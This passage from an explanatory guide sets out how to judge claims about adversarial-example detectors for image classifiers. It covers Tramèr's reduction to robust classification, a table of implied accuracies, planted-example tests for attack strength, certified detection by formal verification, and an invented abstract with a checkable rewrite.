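Compared with 85%, the 90% claim implies a gain of about five points instead of 11. That would still be a record, but a less improbable one. A claim of 95% would be improbable whatever the exact figure at 4/255, because it exceeds the leading model's accuracy on clean images.

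The comparison also needs a reliable figure for the classifier. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported a record robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its method replaces internal values close to the average with the average itself, which makes the gradient zero there. RobustBench now lists the model at 73.10%, after an attack that used a substitute gradient (BPDA). The figure to use is in the leaderboard's separate column for the best known robust accuracy.

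Results for larger perturbations can also be compared with human performance. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of images attacked at 8/255, because the attack had changed what some of the images showed. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that beats people at 8/255.

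### Converting detection rates

Detector papers seldom report robust accuracy. Tramèr estimates it from the error rates:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − classifier's error on natural images − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed

One detector, for example, had a classifier error of 5%, a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% for ℓ2 attacks of size 4. These rates add up to 44%, which may count some images twice, so the robust accuracy is at least 56%. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of 10% at size 2.

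Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table shows five of the 14:

| Detector | Dataset | Size of attack | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best known at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
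| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

A modest claim can also be wrong. The last detector's claim was modest, but the detector is one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already bypassed with adaptive attacks.

### Claims that the reduction does not reach

The theorem applies only to claims about every perturbation within ε. A claim to catch 98% of DeepFool images covers only the images that DeepFool produces. The search in step 2 could land on an image that DeepFool would never make and that the detector misses, so the proof fails. Most results on unseen attacks are of this kind, and they can be true without implying a better classifier. Tramèr treated results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is fair only if the detectors' designers present them that way.

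Several other kinds of claim are out of reach:

- **AUROC alone.** The conversion needs a false-positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold.
- **Attacks with no size limit.** A detection rate for a minimal-norm attack has to come with the perturbation sizes before anyone can choose an ε.
- **Patches.** If one patch covers the top left corner of an image and another covers the bottom right, the two changes together are not a small patch, so the triangle inequality doesn't hold.
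- **Attackers with limited knowledge or queries.** The theorem is about whether an undetected adversarial image exists, and such an attacker may never find it.

### Planting an adversarial example

A detector can also look strong because the attack in the test was weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check for this by altering the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then seeing whether the attack finds one. For each test image x, the procedure is:

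1. Draw many random images inside the perturbation budget around x (usually 999), and label them and x as class 0.
2. Draw one image at the edge of the budget and label it class 1. This is the planted example.
3. Keep all of the classifier's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two classes. Skip x if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack from x, and record whether it finds any image within the budget that the new classifier puts in class 1.

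If the original layers hide useful gradients, they also hide them in the altered model. An attack that fails on the altered model has missed an adversarial example known to exist, so its failure against the real model is weak evidence of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues required attacks to succeed on at least 95% of images in this test.

They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the random search does about as well, the test is too easy. The tester can make it harder by drawing more class 0 images or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example.

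The same construction could test a minimal-norm attack. Because the distance to the planted example is known, the attack should return a perturbation no larger than that distance.

### The version for detectors

With a detector, the planted example has to fool the classifier and go undetected. Zimmermann and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and draw new planted examples until the detector accepts one. They call this the regular test.

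An attack that ignores the detector might pass the regular test, because the detector may flag hardly any of the images near x. So the attack also has to pass the inverted test, which plants an image that the detector flags and reverses the detector's answers. The attack then has to find an image that changes the class *and* gets flagged.

One of the detectors that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, by Yang and colleagues, uses how much each part of the input contributes to the classifier's answer. Yang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 99%, but their attack was not designed to evade the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also matched the internal outputs of a natural image. The new attack scored 99% and cut the robust accuracy to below 12% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

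If a paper claims only to catch attacks that don't take the detector into account, it is unsurprising for its method to fail the version of the test that includes the detector. The appropriate test is then the ordinary version, run on the classifier alone.

### What passing and failing prove

The original evaluations of eleven of the thirteen defences failed the test. Other researchers had already defeated nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues defeated the other two.

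The evaluations of the remaining two defences were flawed but still passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the designers had set it to move inputs away from the predicted class instead of the correct class. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this mistake because the altered classifier always classifies x correctly. For the other defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

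Passing the test therefore shows that the attack can find one kind of adversarial example in a similar model. Adversarial examples in the model the paper evaluates may be harder to find, and the paper may have run the attack with the wrong settings.

A failed test shows that the defence's evaluation is poor evidence, not that the defence is weak. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. The attack that defeated the honeypot detector also fell short of 95%, which suggests that a stronger one exists.

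### Formal verification

Even if every attack tried against a detector fails, an undetected adversarial example may still exist. For each test image, a formal verifier tries to prove that the system rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of it. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy, and no attack within ε, seen or unseen, can push the real accuracy below it.

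Tramèr's reduction also works in reverse, which gives one way to build a detector with a guarantee. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejects any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to z, and the detector accepts z with a wrong class. The classifier must then assign that wrong class to every image within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector can't have accepted z with a wrong class.

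A verifier can do the checking, and the detector then rejects any input for which the verifier finds no proof. The drawback is that the detector also rejects natural images without a proof.

The known results for CIFAR-10 closely fit the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and a separately developed detector system with 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector system had 32% at 16/255.

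These percentages are low because verification works only for small networks. One verified model on RobustBench has five layers. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images that survive the attack. But the model correctly classifies only 44.73% of natural images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, and its perturbation budget for TinyImageNet, a set of reduced photographs, is a single brightness level. Detectors make verification harder because the verifier has to analyse them together with the classifier. A reader will rarely find a proof for a detector on a large model, and should be suspicious of a paper that implies one.

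### What a report must state

A reader can apply these checks only if the paper gives enough detail. It should state:

- **The claim:** whether it covers every perturbation within a given distance or only the listed attacks.
- **The attacks:** which ones supplied examples for training or tuning, which ones only appeared in the test, and the norm, budget, loss, number of steps and software for each.
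- **The natural images:** the classifier's accuracy, how the designers set the threshold, and the false-positive rate on new images.
- **The results:** each attack's success rate and undetected-success rate, the joint undetected-success rate, and the variation between training runs.
- **The perturbation sizes:** for minimal-norm attacks, the median after rounding and a sign that a longer search would not shrink it much.
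- **The attacker's knowledge:** the best adaptive attack and its planted-example scores, or a plain statement that nobody tried one.

Here is an invented abstract that leaves most of this out:

> Our detector achieves 98% detection of unseen attacks on CIFAR-10. We trained it only on PGD with a budget of 8/255, and it generalises to FGSM, BIM, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, with an average AUROC of 99%. It remains effective in the white-box setting.

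FGSM, BIM and AutoAttack are closely related to PGD, so only DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner test a new family of attacks. If the 98% is an average over all five, the detector could catch every image from the first three attacks and only 95% from the other two. The abstract doesn't give the size of the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations, and a poor search for the smallest perturbation would leave them larger and easier to detect. "White-box" may mean only that the attacker had the classifier's weights, not the detector's.

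The abstract also gives no false-positive rate. Suppose the paper reports 5%, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of natural images. If the claim covers every perturbation within 8/255, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least 100 − 5 − 5 − 2 = 88%, slightly above the estimated record of 85%. The designers would then need to explain how they reached that accuracy and show that their attack finds planted examples. If the claim covers only the five attacks, the reduction doesn't apply, and the word "unseen" overstates what the test showed.

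A version that a reader could check would sound less impressive:

> We trained a detector on ℓ∞ PGD with a budget of 8/255. It flags 5.3% of new natural images. FMN and HopSkipJump, which we did not use during development, fooled the classifier on all 1,000 test images, with a median perturbation of one brightness level after rounding. The detector missed 12% of the FMN images and 9% of the HopSkipJump images, and it missed at least one of the two attacks on 17% of the originals. An adaptive attack that passed both planted-example tests fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 71% of images, with perturbations within 8/255.
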